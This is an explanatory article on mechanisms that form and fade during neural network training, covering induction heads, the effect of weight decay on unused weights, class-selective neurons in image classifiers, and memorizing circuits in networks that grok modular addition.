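# Transient and vestigial mechanisms in neural networks: what earlier stages of training leave behind

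## How mechanisms change during training, and how to recognize a leftover

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections on example data. By the end of training, groups of the network's parts carry out computations that researchers can identify, such as copying a word from earlier in a text. Such a group is usually called a mechanism, or circuit. Most research on mechanisms studies finished networks. A smaller body of work follows networks during training, when a network can solve its task one way for thousands of steps and then switch to another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training as a sequence of formation, competition and abrupt transitions.

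A mechanism is transient if it governs the network's behavior for part of training and later stops doing so. Parts of it may survive in the finished network. A surviving part is vestigial if it has lost the use that explains why it formed and now contributes little. The word comes from biology, where the human tailbone is the standard example. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls certain neurons in image classifiers "a vestigial remnant of early training". Those neurons are the first of eight cases in the sections below, which all address when training history explains a part of a network better than its present function does.

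### Weights, loss and checkpoints

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of training data. A language model, for instance, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave the token that actually came next a low probability. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This quantity is the gradient. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

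$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Each update is called a step, and a long training run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

The update rule responds only to the present weights and batch, so a solution forms because it lowers the loss at that moment, whether or not it leads to a better one. For example, the transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* train on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They begin with uniform guesses, then learn to predict from how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence, and then switch rapidly to the correct statistics of symbol pairs. The paper also reports evidence that the simpler solutions delay the final one.

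To see mechanisms change, researchers need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from particular moments in training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful public collection for language models, with 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The checkpoints were saved at initialization, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. All the models were trained on public data in the same order, and the released tools show what each batch contained. A mechanism that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints would go unnoticed, which is one reason the early checkpoints are closer together.

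### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Most of the cases concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Layers contain attention blocks, which move information between positions, and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks), which process each position separately.

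An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position $j$ a head computes a query vector $q_j$, and at each position $i$ up to that point a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head brings over:

$$\text{out}_j = W_O \sum_{i \le j} a_{ij}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_i\,(q_j \cdot k_i)$$

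The softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and the head writes its result into the stream through the matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, while values separately determine what it carries over.

The best-studied circuit made of such heads is the induction circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A model that picks up the repetition should continue with "sat", and two heads in different layers produce that answer.

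1. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its attention, at every position, to the position just before, and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "sat" now holds two pieces of information: the token here is "sat", and the token before it was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "cat". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" encodes "cat". Query and key match, and the attention lands on "sat", one place to the right of the first "cat".
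3. The value at that position carries the identity "sat". The head writes it into the stream at the second "cat", and the probability of "sat" as the next token goes up.

A single attention layer cannot do this. Before any head has run, the stream at "sat" contains nothing about "cat", so a query for "cat" could match only the first "cat", and that position holds no information about what came next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason why two layers are needed.

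An induction circuit works on any tokens. If B followed A earlier, then A makes B more likely now, whether the text is English or random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. Because this definition depends only on behavior, a researcher can score every head in a model at every checkpoint and see when an induction head appears. In language models it appears early and abruptly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) note in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that this coincides with a marked phase change in the loss, and that the dynamics behind it remain poorly understood.

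Ablation is the standard way to find out whether a component matters. The researcher replaces the component's output and measures how much worse the network performs. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Another substitutes the component's average output, which keeps the input to later layers closer to what they normally receive. Ablation can also reveal components that are useful only for what they supply to others. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head doesn't contribute directly to the prediction of "sat", but ablating it would disable the induction head, whose keys depend on it.

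### Four fates of an early mechanism

By the end of training, one of four things has happened to a mechanism that formed early. Later training may have removed it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this happening to the memorizing components of small networks that grok, meaning that their test accuracy rises suddenly long after they have fitted their training set. The mechanism may still be present although the network's output no longer depends on it. A different computation may have reused its parts, as when a later circuit uses the output of an existing previous-token head. Or the mechanism may remain in full use.

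A mechanism is vestigial only if it remains without a use. Age alone doesn't show this, and some of the oldest structure in a language model seems to matter a good deal. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. A feature is a recurring pattern in a model's internal activity, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the activity down into a few active patterns at a time. In the 160-million-parameter model they found 51 features with stable histories, 37 of which were present by step 1,000, when the model could barely predict text. Removing all 51 at once raised the loss by 0.90 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), compared with a final loss of about 2.9.

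The comparison groups complicate this result. In the same model, removing 49 features of similar rank but unstable history raised the loss by 0.57 nats, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for the stable features. Removing 52 narrow features did not raise the loss. In the 410-million-parameter model, the increase was 0.52 nats for the stable features, 0.14 for the unstable ones and 0.24 for the narrow ones, so the order of the two control groups flips. In both models, removing the old, stable features raised the loss the most, which is enough to rule out treating early structure as leftover by default.

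Stecher and colleagues call their stable population a "scaffold", but elsewhere the word means a structure that training needs for a time and the finished network can do without. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) describes a scaffold of this second kind, a modified way for a recurrent network to read its own memory that helps it learn. Seven of nine networks that had learned the task with the modified read still solved it after the researchers removed that read, although mean accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. Adding it after training to twelve networks that had failed to learn and were at chance did not rescue any of them. When the researchers phased out the modified read over the last 30% of training, 12 of 16 runs ended between 95.4% and 99.8% accuracy, and the final models did not contain it.

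Whether a network can later work without a built-in aid depends on how it was trained. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers given a built-in bias towards certain positions. Under ordinary training, the networks became permanently dependent on the bias. When the training schedule smoothly reduced the bias to zero, they learned the task and then worked without it. Switching the bias off abruptly did not have the same effect. The evidence comes from synthetic retrieval tasks and models of at most four layers, and the result did not carry over cleanly to a regression task.

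*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) divides the fates of circuits differently, into survival, destruction in a phase transition, and destruction by weight decay. It treats the final model as the set of surviving circuits, but does not distinguish survivors that do something from leftovers, which survive but do nothing.

### Why unused structure need not disappear

Gradient descent does not clear out mechanisms the network no longer uses, because the loss has no term that penalizes them. If moving a weight does not change the loss, the gradient for that weight is zero, and the update leaves the weight where it was.

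What does act on idle weights is weight decay, a pressure that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed the form now common in practice, which applies the shrinkage directly to the weights and keeps it apart from the gradient. Their optimizer, AdamW, is a version of Adam, a method that rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. As PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements it, each step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, and then adds the gradient-based update. For a weight with no loss gradient the second part is zero, and after $t$ steps

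$$w_t = w_0\,(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx w_0\, e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

The weight falls to $1/e$ of its starting value, about 37%, in roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. The illustrative figures below come from the formula with a constant learning rate and are not measurements of any network.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Steps to fall to $1/e$ | Left after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
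| 0.001 | 1 | about 1,000 | practically nothing |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | about 100,000 | about 37% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | about 1,000,000 | about 90% |

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that receives no gradient falls to $1/e$ of its value in about 1,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues used these values and trained for 40,000 steps, long enough for such a weight to all but vanish. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the same weight loses only about 10% in 100,000 steps, so an unused mechanism could remain almost intact in the finished network. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a frequent choice of $\lambda$, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for language models. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta$ still at 0.0001, more than a third of the weight remains after 100,000 steps.

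The effect of a weight decay setting $\lambda$ depends on which convention a paper uses. Loshchilov and Hutter's formula multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda$ at each step, without the learning rate, so $\lambda = 0.01$ would shrink them to $1/e$ of their size in about 100 steps. The PyTorch version, which *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out, multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so the same 0.01 shrinks weights far more slowly.

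The older method of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss behaves differently under Adam. An idle weight's only gradient comes from the penalty, $\lambda w$, and Adam divides this gradient by its own typical size. The two roughly cancel, so the weight moves towards zero by about $\eta$ per step, whatever the value of $\lambda$. By this estimate, an idle weight would vanish within thousands of steps rather than hundreds of thousands. The slow decay of leftovers therefore depends on decoupled weight decay at mild settings, and a network trained in another way may keep far fewer of them.

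The calculation is idealized in other ways too. Hardly any weight in a real network has a gradient of exactly zero, and Adam magnifies small gradients, so an idle component can drift as well as shrink. A head's contribution depends on the product of two weight matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, so if each keeps 90% of its size, the contribution keeps about 81%. Gradients also push out a harmful component much faster than decay would. The formula shows that an unused structure can last, but not whether any particular structure is unused.

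### Four tests

Settling that takes experiments, and every case below goes through the same four tests.

**Earlier use** means that the component mattered at some earlier point in training, which researchers can test by ablating it at early checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues used this method, analyzing 34 transformers over the course of training and running more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from earlier text in the input rather than from changes to the weights, as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In small models, removing induction heads cut this improvement sharply. They acknowledge that their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

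A test of whether a mechanism was used earlier in training has to start from the early network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the common practice of analyzing the finished mechanism, deriving a measure from it, and applying that measure to earlier checkpoints. This works well for tracing how the final mechanism developed, but it cannot detect a mechanism that disappeared during training, because nothing in the finished network would suggest what to measure.

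To test **present use**, whether a component matters now, researchers ablate it in the finished network. A small effect doesn't prove that the component was unused, because another circuit may take over when it is removed. Researchers can check for this by searching for the substitute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy in four models, then reran the same discovery method on what remained. The best circuit found in this second search reproduced practically none of the behavior. Several components can also share a function, so that each looks dispensable when removed alone. Stecher and colleagues found that ablating features one at a time did not distinguish the broad, stable ones from the narrow ones, and that the gap appeared only when they removed whole groups together. The result also depends on the inputs,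 since a head that does little on ordinary prose may be active on code.

**Descent** is the test of whether the component in the finished network is the same one that did the early work. This is fairly simple to check for an attention head, because it occupies a fixed place in a fixed layer, and researchers can follow its weights and behavior across checkpoints. Features have no fixed place, so Stecher and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and paired up features whose activity over the same 20,000 token positions correlated at 0.5 or more. Such a pairing is an inference, and with only seven checkpoints the gaps between them are wide. The test is needed because an algorithm can persist while the parts that run it change, and the same parts can come to run a different algorithm. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues cites work by Tigges and colleagues (2024)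 in which the high-level mechanisms stayed the same over training while the individual neurons taking part changed considerably.

These three results together sort the fates.

| Fate | Earlier use | Present use | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | yes | none | nothing left to trace |
| Remains unused (vestigial) | yes | little or none | same component |
| Parts reused | yes | yes, in a different computation | same component |
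| Stays in full use | yes | yes, in the same computation | same component |

**Dependence** means that the component would not exist without the early phase. A head that served an early mechanism and now does nothing might have formed anyway, for an unrelated reason. Some structure predates training: about 35% of the stable features that Stecher and colleagues found in the smaller model were already weakly active in the random initial weights. To test for dependence, one can train the model again with the early phase suppressed and see whether the component still appears.

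Muşat and colleagues ran a clean test of whether one mechanism needs others in order to form. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer to give the right label for an item after seeing a list of item and label pairs. They proved that, starting from all-zero weights and under some assumptions about the data, training can move the network in only 19 directions, however many weights it has. The network moves far along only three of them, which together make up an induction circuit. One links each label to the item before it, another links the query item to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When the researchers trained again with the other 16 directions blocked, the induction circuit still formed, slightly sooner than before, so in this setting it did not depend on anything else the network might have been building.

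In a network of ordinary size, nobody can list the directions of training in advance, and blocking an early mechanism may disturb other things that form at the same time. Suppressing an early phase also takes more compute than changing a late one, because nearly the whole run has to be repeated. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues had checkpoints to restart from, so they could test the influence of late training data on gender bias by rerunning only the last 7% or 21% of training with the pronouns changed.

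## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "Labrador retriever". Some of its neurons are class-selective, meaning they respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* gives the example of neurons that activate most strongly for Labradors. Class-selective neurons are expected near the output, because the last layers have to tell the classes apart. But they also appear in early and middle layers, where researchers can switch them off with little loss of accuracy.

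In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) argue that class-selective neurons are left over from the first few epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through all the training images). Their experiments give good evidence that selectivity matters early in training, but weaker evidence that the selective neurons in the finished network are remnants of that phase.

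### How to measure selectivity

Most of the networks in this research are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responded at each place. Researchers call the map a channel and usually treat it as one neuron. To measure selectivity, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, averaged a channel's map into one number per test image, and then averaged those numbers over all the images of each class. Their selectivity index compares the class with the highest average, $\mu_{max}$, with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

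$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one class. If a channel averages 3 on Labradors and 1 on everything else, its index is 0.5. Ranadive and colleagues found average values of about 0.2 to 0.3 in the early parts of trained ResNets (a common family of image classifiers), about 0.4 further on and about 0.7 in the last part. A channel with an index of 0.3 responds a little less than twice as strongly to its top class as to the rest, so many channels described as "class-selective" still respond substantially to other classes.

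The index can be misleadingly low or high. A channel with a little information about many classes gets a low score, so Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does detect such channels, and got similar results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe the opposite error. A channel that responded only to ten cat pictures would score 1, although it would miss nearly all the cats.

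### Finished networks need little of it

To test whether networks depend most on their class-selective units, Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time in three kinds of trained network: a small fully connected one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes). They set each unit's activity to zero because, in the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing it with its average did more damage. In the digit networks, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was close to zero, at 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective channels mattered less. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, while in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In the ImageNet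 network, too, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation at the end of training can't show whether a network ever needed to learn selectivity, because it measures the effect of removing a neuron from a network that trained with it. Removing one neuron at a time also misses any redundancy among neurons. They cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who removed units in groups and got results suggesting that selectivity was useful after all. They also cite Zhou and colleagues (2018), who found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy often stayed the same.

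Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks under direct pressure for or against selectivity. They added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{class} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $L_{class}$ is the usual classification loss and $\overline{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the channels of each layer and then over the layers. When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so gradient descent reduces selectivity along with the classification errors. When $\alpha$ is positive, selectivity lowers the loss.

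Without a penalty on class selectivity, a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset smaller than ImageNet, reached a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. At $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%, averaged over 20 runs. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity was down to 0.12 and accuracy had returned to the unpenalized level. Accuracy kept falling as the penalty was strengthened beyond $\alpha = -3.5$. In the conference version of the paper, Leavitt and Morcos (2021) also report a gain of about 1% for a ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet.

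On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy. A ResNet20 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at $\alpha = 5$ the ResNet18 reached only about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of channels, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations they could find. That upper bound also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks had mostly lost the selectivity rather than redistributed it. Suppressing selectivity only in the first three layers raised the ResNet18's accuracy and had little effect on the ResNet20's. Suppressing it only in the last three layers raised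 the ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered the ResNet20's.

These results made it harder to explain why training produces so much selectivity. Nearly all of the penalties stayed at the same strength throughout training, and the ablations were done only at the end, so neither method could show whether selectivity was useful for just a few epochs.

### The first epochs

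Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs, each from different random weights, and computed the index of every channel after each epoch. A ResNet-50 has an initial convolution followed by four modules, numbered 4 to 7 in the paper. Each module is a stack of blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input to its output, much like the residual stream in a transformer.

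Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. Extra checkpoints from that epoch show that the rise happened within the first 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the epoch. Selectivity then dropped over the next three to five epochs and slowly levelled off in modules 4, 5 and 6, but it stayed high in module 7 until the end of training.

To test whether the early selectivity affected accuracy, they ablated channels at successive epochs. Within one module, they switched off more and more channels, starting with the most selective, and recorded the drop in accuracy. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch to run from 0 to 100, because a network is much less accurate after one epoch than after ninety and the raw curves would not be comparable. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the channels in random order.

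In modules 4 and 6, removing selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later. Removing random channels did about the same damage throughout, so the change does not come from networks being more fragile in general early in training. The trend in module 5 was unclear. In module 7, selective channels mattered more than random ones at every epoch, as expected so close to the output.

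Ranadive and colleagues base their explanation of the early selectivity on how similar the layers are at the start of training. They compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that is high when two layers represent the same pairs of images as similar. In the first few epochs, module 4 was very similar to module 7 and to the final layer, which produces the class scores. The similarity then dropped and stayed low for the rest of training. They conclude that the young network is close to linear, with its layers adding little to their input. A crude class signal in an early module can then travel along the skip connections and contribute directly to the decision, and all the layers become selective together. This direct route stops being useful later, when the layers specialize.

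The account fits the timing, but it remains a conjecture, as they acknowledge. A nearly linear network would have similar layers, but CKA doesn't test linearity. They also didn't cut the path from the early modules to the output to check whether the signal took it.

### Suppressing selectivity at different times

The stronger evidence comes from turning on Leavitt and Morcos's penalty at chosen points in training. Ranadive and colleagues applied it only to modules 4 to 6, leaving module 7 unpenalized, and used a strength of $\alpha = -20$ in the main experiment. Epoch 0 is the untrained network.

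| Penalty on selectivity | Result compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| $\alpha = -20$ from epoch 0 | clearly worse throughout, in five runs |
| $\alpha = -20$ from epoch 0, kept on for 60 epochs | never catches up |
| $\alpha = -20$ starting at any of epochs 1 to 5 | about the same |
| $\alpha = -20$ for the first four epochs only | worse at first, recovers by about epoch 20 |
| $\alpha = -1$ from epoch 0 | about the same |

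At $\alpha = -5$, networks with suppression starting at epoch 0 already did worse than those with suppression starting at epoch 5, and at $-10$ the gap was large. Strong suppression therefore did lasting damage only if it began in the first epoch and continued afterward. Most of these runs lasted 20 epochs, less than a quarter of a full training run, so a small harm from late suppression could still appear in longer runs.

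These results are compatible with the gains Leavitt and Morcos reported. Their ResNet18 did best at $\alpha = -1$, a strength at which the penalty made no difference to the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even when applied from epoch 0. Their networks began to perform worse at a few times that strength, with the penalty applied from the start of training. A mild penalty removes excess selectivity but leaves much of the early rise in place, while a strong one applied from the start removes the rise altogether.

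Ranadive and colleagues credit timing for why their networks tolerated $\alpha = -20$, a much stronger penalty than earlier networks could withstand. In their appendix, they also credit leaving the last module unpenalized. Their study also differs from Leavitt and Morcos's in images and network size. Leavitt and Morcos tried phasing the penalty in over the first epochs and found results similar to those with a constant penalty, which is somewhat hard to explain by timing alone. But a gradually increasing penalty still acts during the first epoch, so it is a weaker test than a penalty that starts after that epoch.

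It is harder to tell whether the harm comes from the missing selectivity or from any large disturbance in the first epoch. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. At $\alpha = -20$, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds a penalty of 6, which is nearly as large as the classification loss at the start of training. At $\alpha = -1$, the penalty would be 0.3.

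Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs, at strengths from +1 to +20, also made the networks worse. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity on its own. Another possible explanation is that a network without useful features is easily disrupted by a push in either direction. But the penalty on selectivity does almost no harm at epoch 5, when it is even larger relative to the classification loss because that loss has fallen. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property during the first epoch would help to separate the two explanations.

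When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed class selectivity from epoch 0, the network predicted a few classes far too often early in training. They suspect that without selective channels the network has trouble learning at first and overfits to a few classes.

The result belongs to a larger body of work on early training. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists several things that happen within the first iterations or epochs, including a critical period, when a disturbance has effects that later training doesn't undo. Ranadive and colleagues use the same term and cite work by Achille and colleagues (2018), in which corrupted data early in training permanently impaired the final network. The effect that Ranadive and colleagues found is milder, because a network that they freed from the penalty after four epochs was delayed but caught up, whereas one under a permanent penalty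 stayed behind. Selectivity in the first epoch is therefore more of a help than a requirement.

### Leftover or by-product

Ranadive and colleagues call the class selectivity that remains in early and middle layers "a vestige". By the previous section's tests, it would be one only if it was used early in training, is little used now, and descends from the early neurons.

There is solid evidence that networks use class selectivity early in training, but little evidence that they rely on individual selective neurons. At every epoch, including the first, removing random channels from modules 4 to 6 hurt accuracy more than removing the most selective ones. Even at their peak importance, the most selective channels mattered less than ordinary ones, and they became more dispensable afterwards. This is compatible with the penalty results, because the penalty lowers the class preference of all channels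 at once, while the ablation starts with the most selective ones. Early in training, a network may therefore depend on mild class preferences spread over many channels and hardly at all on the few highly selective ones.

The network makes little use of the class-selective channels in modules 4 to 6, where ablating them or suppressing selectivity late in training has little effect on performance. The selective channels in module 7 are in full use, so they cannot be called vestigial.

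Nobody in these studies tested whether the neurons that are selective at the end of training are the same ones that were selective early on. Ranadive and colleagues tracked averages over whole modules and blocks, and an average can stay at 0.4 while individual channels change. A channel that was selective in epoch 1 may have lost its preference by epoch 5, and another may have acquired one at epoch 40. Because a channel keeps its place in the network, anyone with the checkpoints could easily compare each channel's selectivity index and favorite class after the first epoch and at the end. A strong match would support the view that the selective channels are remnants of early training. Without that evidence, "vestigial" can describe a module's selectivity but not that of individual neurons.

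Some evidence suggests that final selectivity doesn't depend on the early peak, which counts against the vestigial reading. Ranadive and colleagues also trained two smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, and saw the early rise in selectivity only in modules 6 and 7. Modules 4 and 5 showed no early peak, yet their selectivity settled at about the same level as in the ResNet-50, between 0.2 and 0.3. If the final selectivity of these modules were left over from an early peak, it should have been lower in the smaller networks. A peak much shorter than an epoch could have been missed, but the more natural conclusion is that ordinary training keeps these modules at that level whether or not a peak comes first. Suppressing selectivity from epoch 0 also harmed the smaller networks, so the harm doesn't require a visible peak in every module.

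The rate of weight decay supports the same conclusion. The ResNet-50 runs used a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum adds up past updates, and at 0.9 it makes the effective learning rate about ten times larger. With these settings, an idle weight would shrink to 37% of its size in about 10,000 steps, or two epochs. Unless the learning rate dropped very early, a part of the network that did nothing after epoch 5 would have nearly vanished well before epoch 90.

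The estimate is rough because ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activity and so hides much of the shrinkage in the weights behind it. But channels that remain active for 85 more epochs probably receive gradients that maintain them, and their class preference may be a side effect of their other functions. If training continually produces moderate selectivity, that selectivity would be a steady by-product rather than a remnant of an earlier stage.

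An existing run would help to decide between the two. Some networks spent only their first four epochs under the penalty and then recovered their accuracy. If their selectivity also returned to the usual level instead of staying low, the final selectivity does not need the early phase. Ranadive and colleagues describe the recovery in terms of accuracy.

Later research bears on the question only indirectly. Robinson (2025) studied neurons that respond like specialized neurons in brains, across a range of well-performing artificial networks. Such neurons could appear even in layers without a nonlinear activation function, and whether they appeared depended more on properties of the training than on the architecture. This is consistent with class selectivity being a by-product of learning, though it concerns a different kind of specialization. *IRIS* (2026) measured preferences for edges at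 a particular angle in the public training checkpoints of a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Early layers acquired this selectivity very early in training, while deeper layers lost theirs gradually, unlike the sudden drop in the ResNet-50. *IRIS* attributes the loss to the deeper layers representing more of the image's meaning.

Accounts of this case since 2023 have been more confident than the experiments warrant. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues, which uses the case to argue for studying training history, treats the vestigial interpretation as established. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, a coauthor of the position paper, says that preventing a model from developing highly selective neurons improves its performance. A mild penalty on selectivity did improve the performance of ResNets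 on Tiny ImageNet, but the penalty brought no improvement on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet a strong penalty from the first epoch made the network worse.

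## Memorizing circuits after grokking

Small networks that learn arithmetic are a good place to look for remains of an abandoned solution, because they first memorize their training examples and later learn the general rule. Researchers know the final algorithm almost neuron by neuron, so they can subtract it and examine whatever else the network contains. This is harder in image classifiers, where researchers have not worked out what a class-selective neuron computes and so can't easily tell whether an old one still has its original function.

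### The task and its two solutions

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as they do on a clock, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network reads the numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, and chooses one of 113 answers. The researchers trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so an epoch here is a single step.

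The network memorizes the answers early on, so training accuracy reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low. It groks only after about 10,000 epochs, when test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% because the network can now add.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) write in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that they don't understand the algorithm the memorizing circuit uses to store answers. They distinguish at least two versions of it, one that gives $a+b$ and $b+a$ the same answer and one that doesn't.

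The general solution is much better understood. It represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

1. The embedding, the matrix that turns each input token into a vector, represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. By the addition rule of trigonometry, the cosine of a sum is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and a similar rule gives the sine.
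3. For each possible answer $c$, the output matrices compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1, its maximum, exactly when $c$ is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies. The total is the logit of $c$, the score that the softmax turns into a probability.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would beat some wrong ones by only a tiny margin. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At $k=35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network in the study used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

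A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry these frequencies from the MLP layer's activations, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Both solutions answer the training questions correctly, so you can't tell from the ordinary loss on those questions which one a network is using. Nanda and colleagues separated them with two further measures. For these, they wrote the network's logits, over all pairs of inputs, as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, and then deleted some of the waves.

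**Restricted loss** is the loss when only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies are kept. It is low if the general circuit works, whatever else the network contains.

**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions after only the key frequencies are removed. It is low if the network can still answer from memory. Memorized answers have no regular pattern, so they should be spread over all the frequencies, and removing a few should hardly affect them.

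Both measures require the final frequencies, so a researcher can compute them only after training. Excluded loss can still detect a mechanism that later vanishes, because it tracks everything outside the final mechanism, but it can't identify what that remainder is.

Together, the measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
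| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general circuit exists well before test accuracy jumps, and it grows for about 8,000 epochs while test loss hardly changes. Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy with only the key frequencies kept, and this improved before the network's actual accuracy did. A researcher who watched only test accuracy would conclude that the network learned to add around epoch 10,000, thousands of epochs later than it did.

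The delay occurs because the memorizing circuit also produces confident but wrong scores for questions it has never seen. The two circuits agree on training questions, but on test questions the wrong scores compete with the general circuit's correct ones, and the network answers correctly only once the wrong scores are weak enough. Test accuracy jumps when the memorizing circuit is removed.

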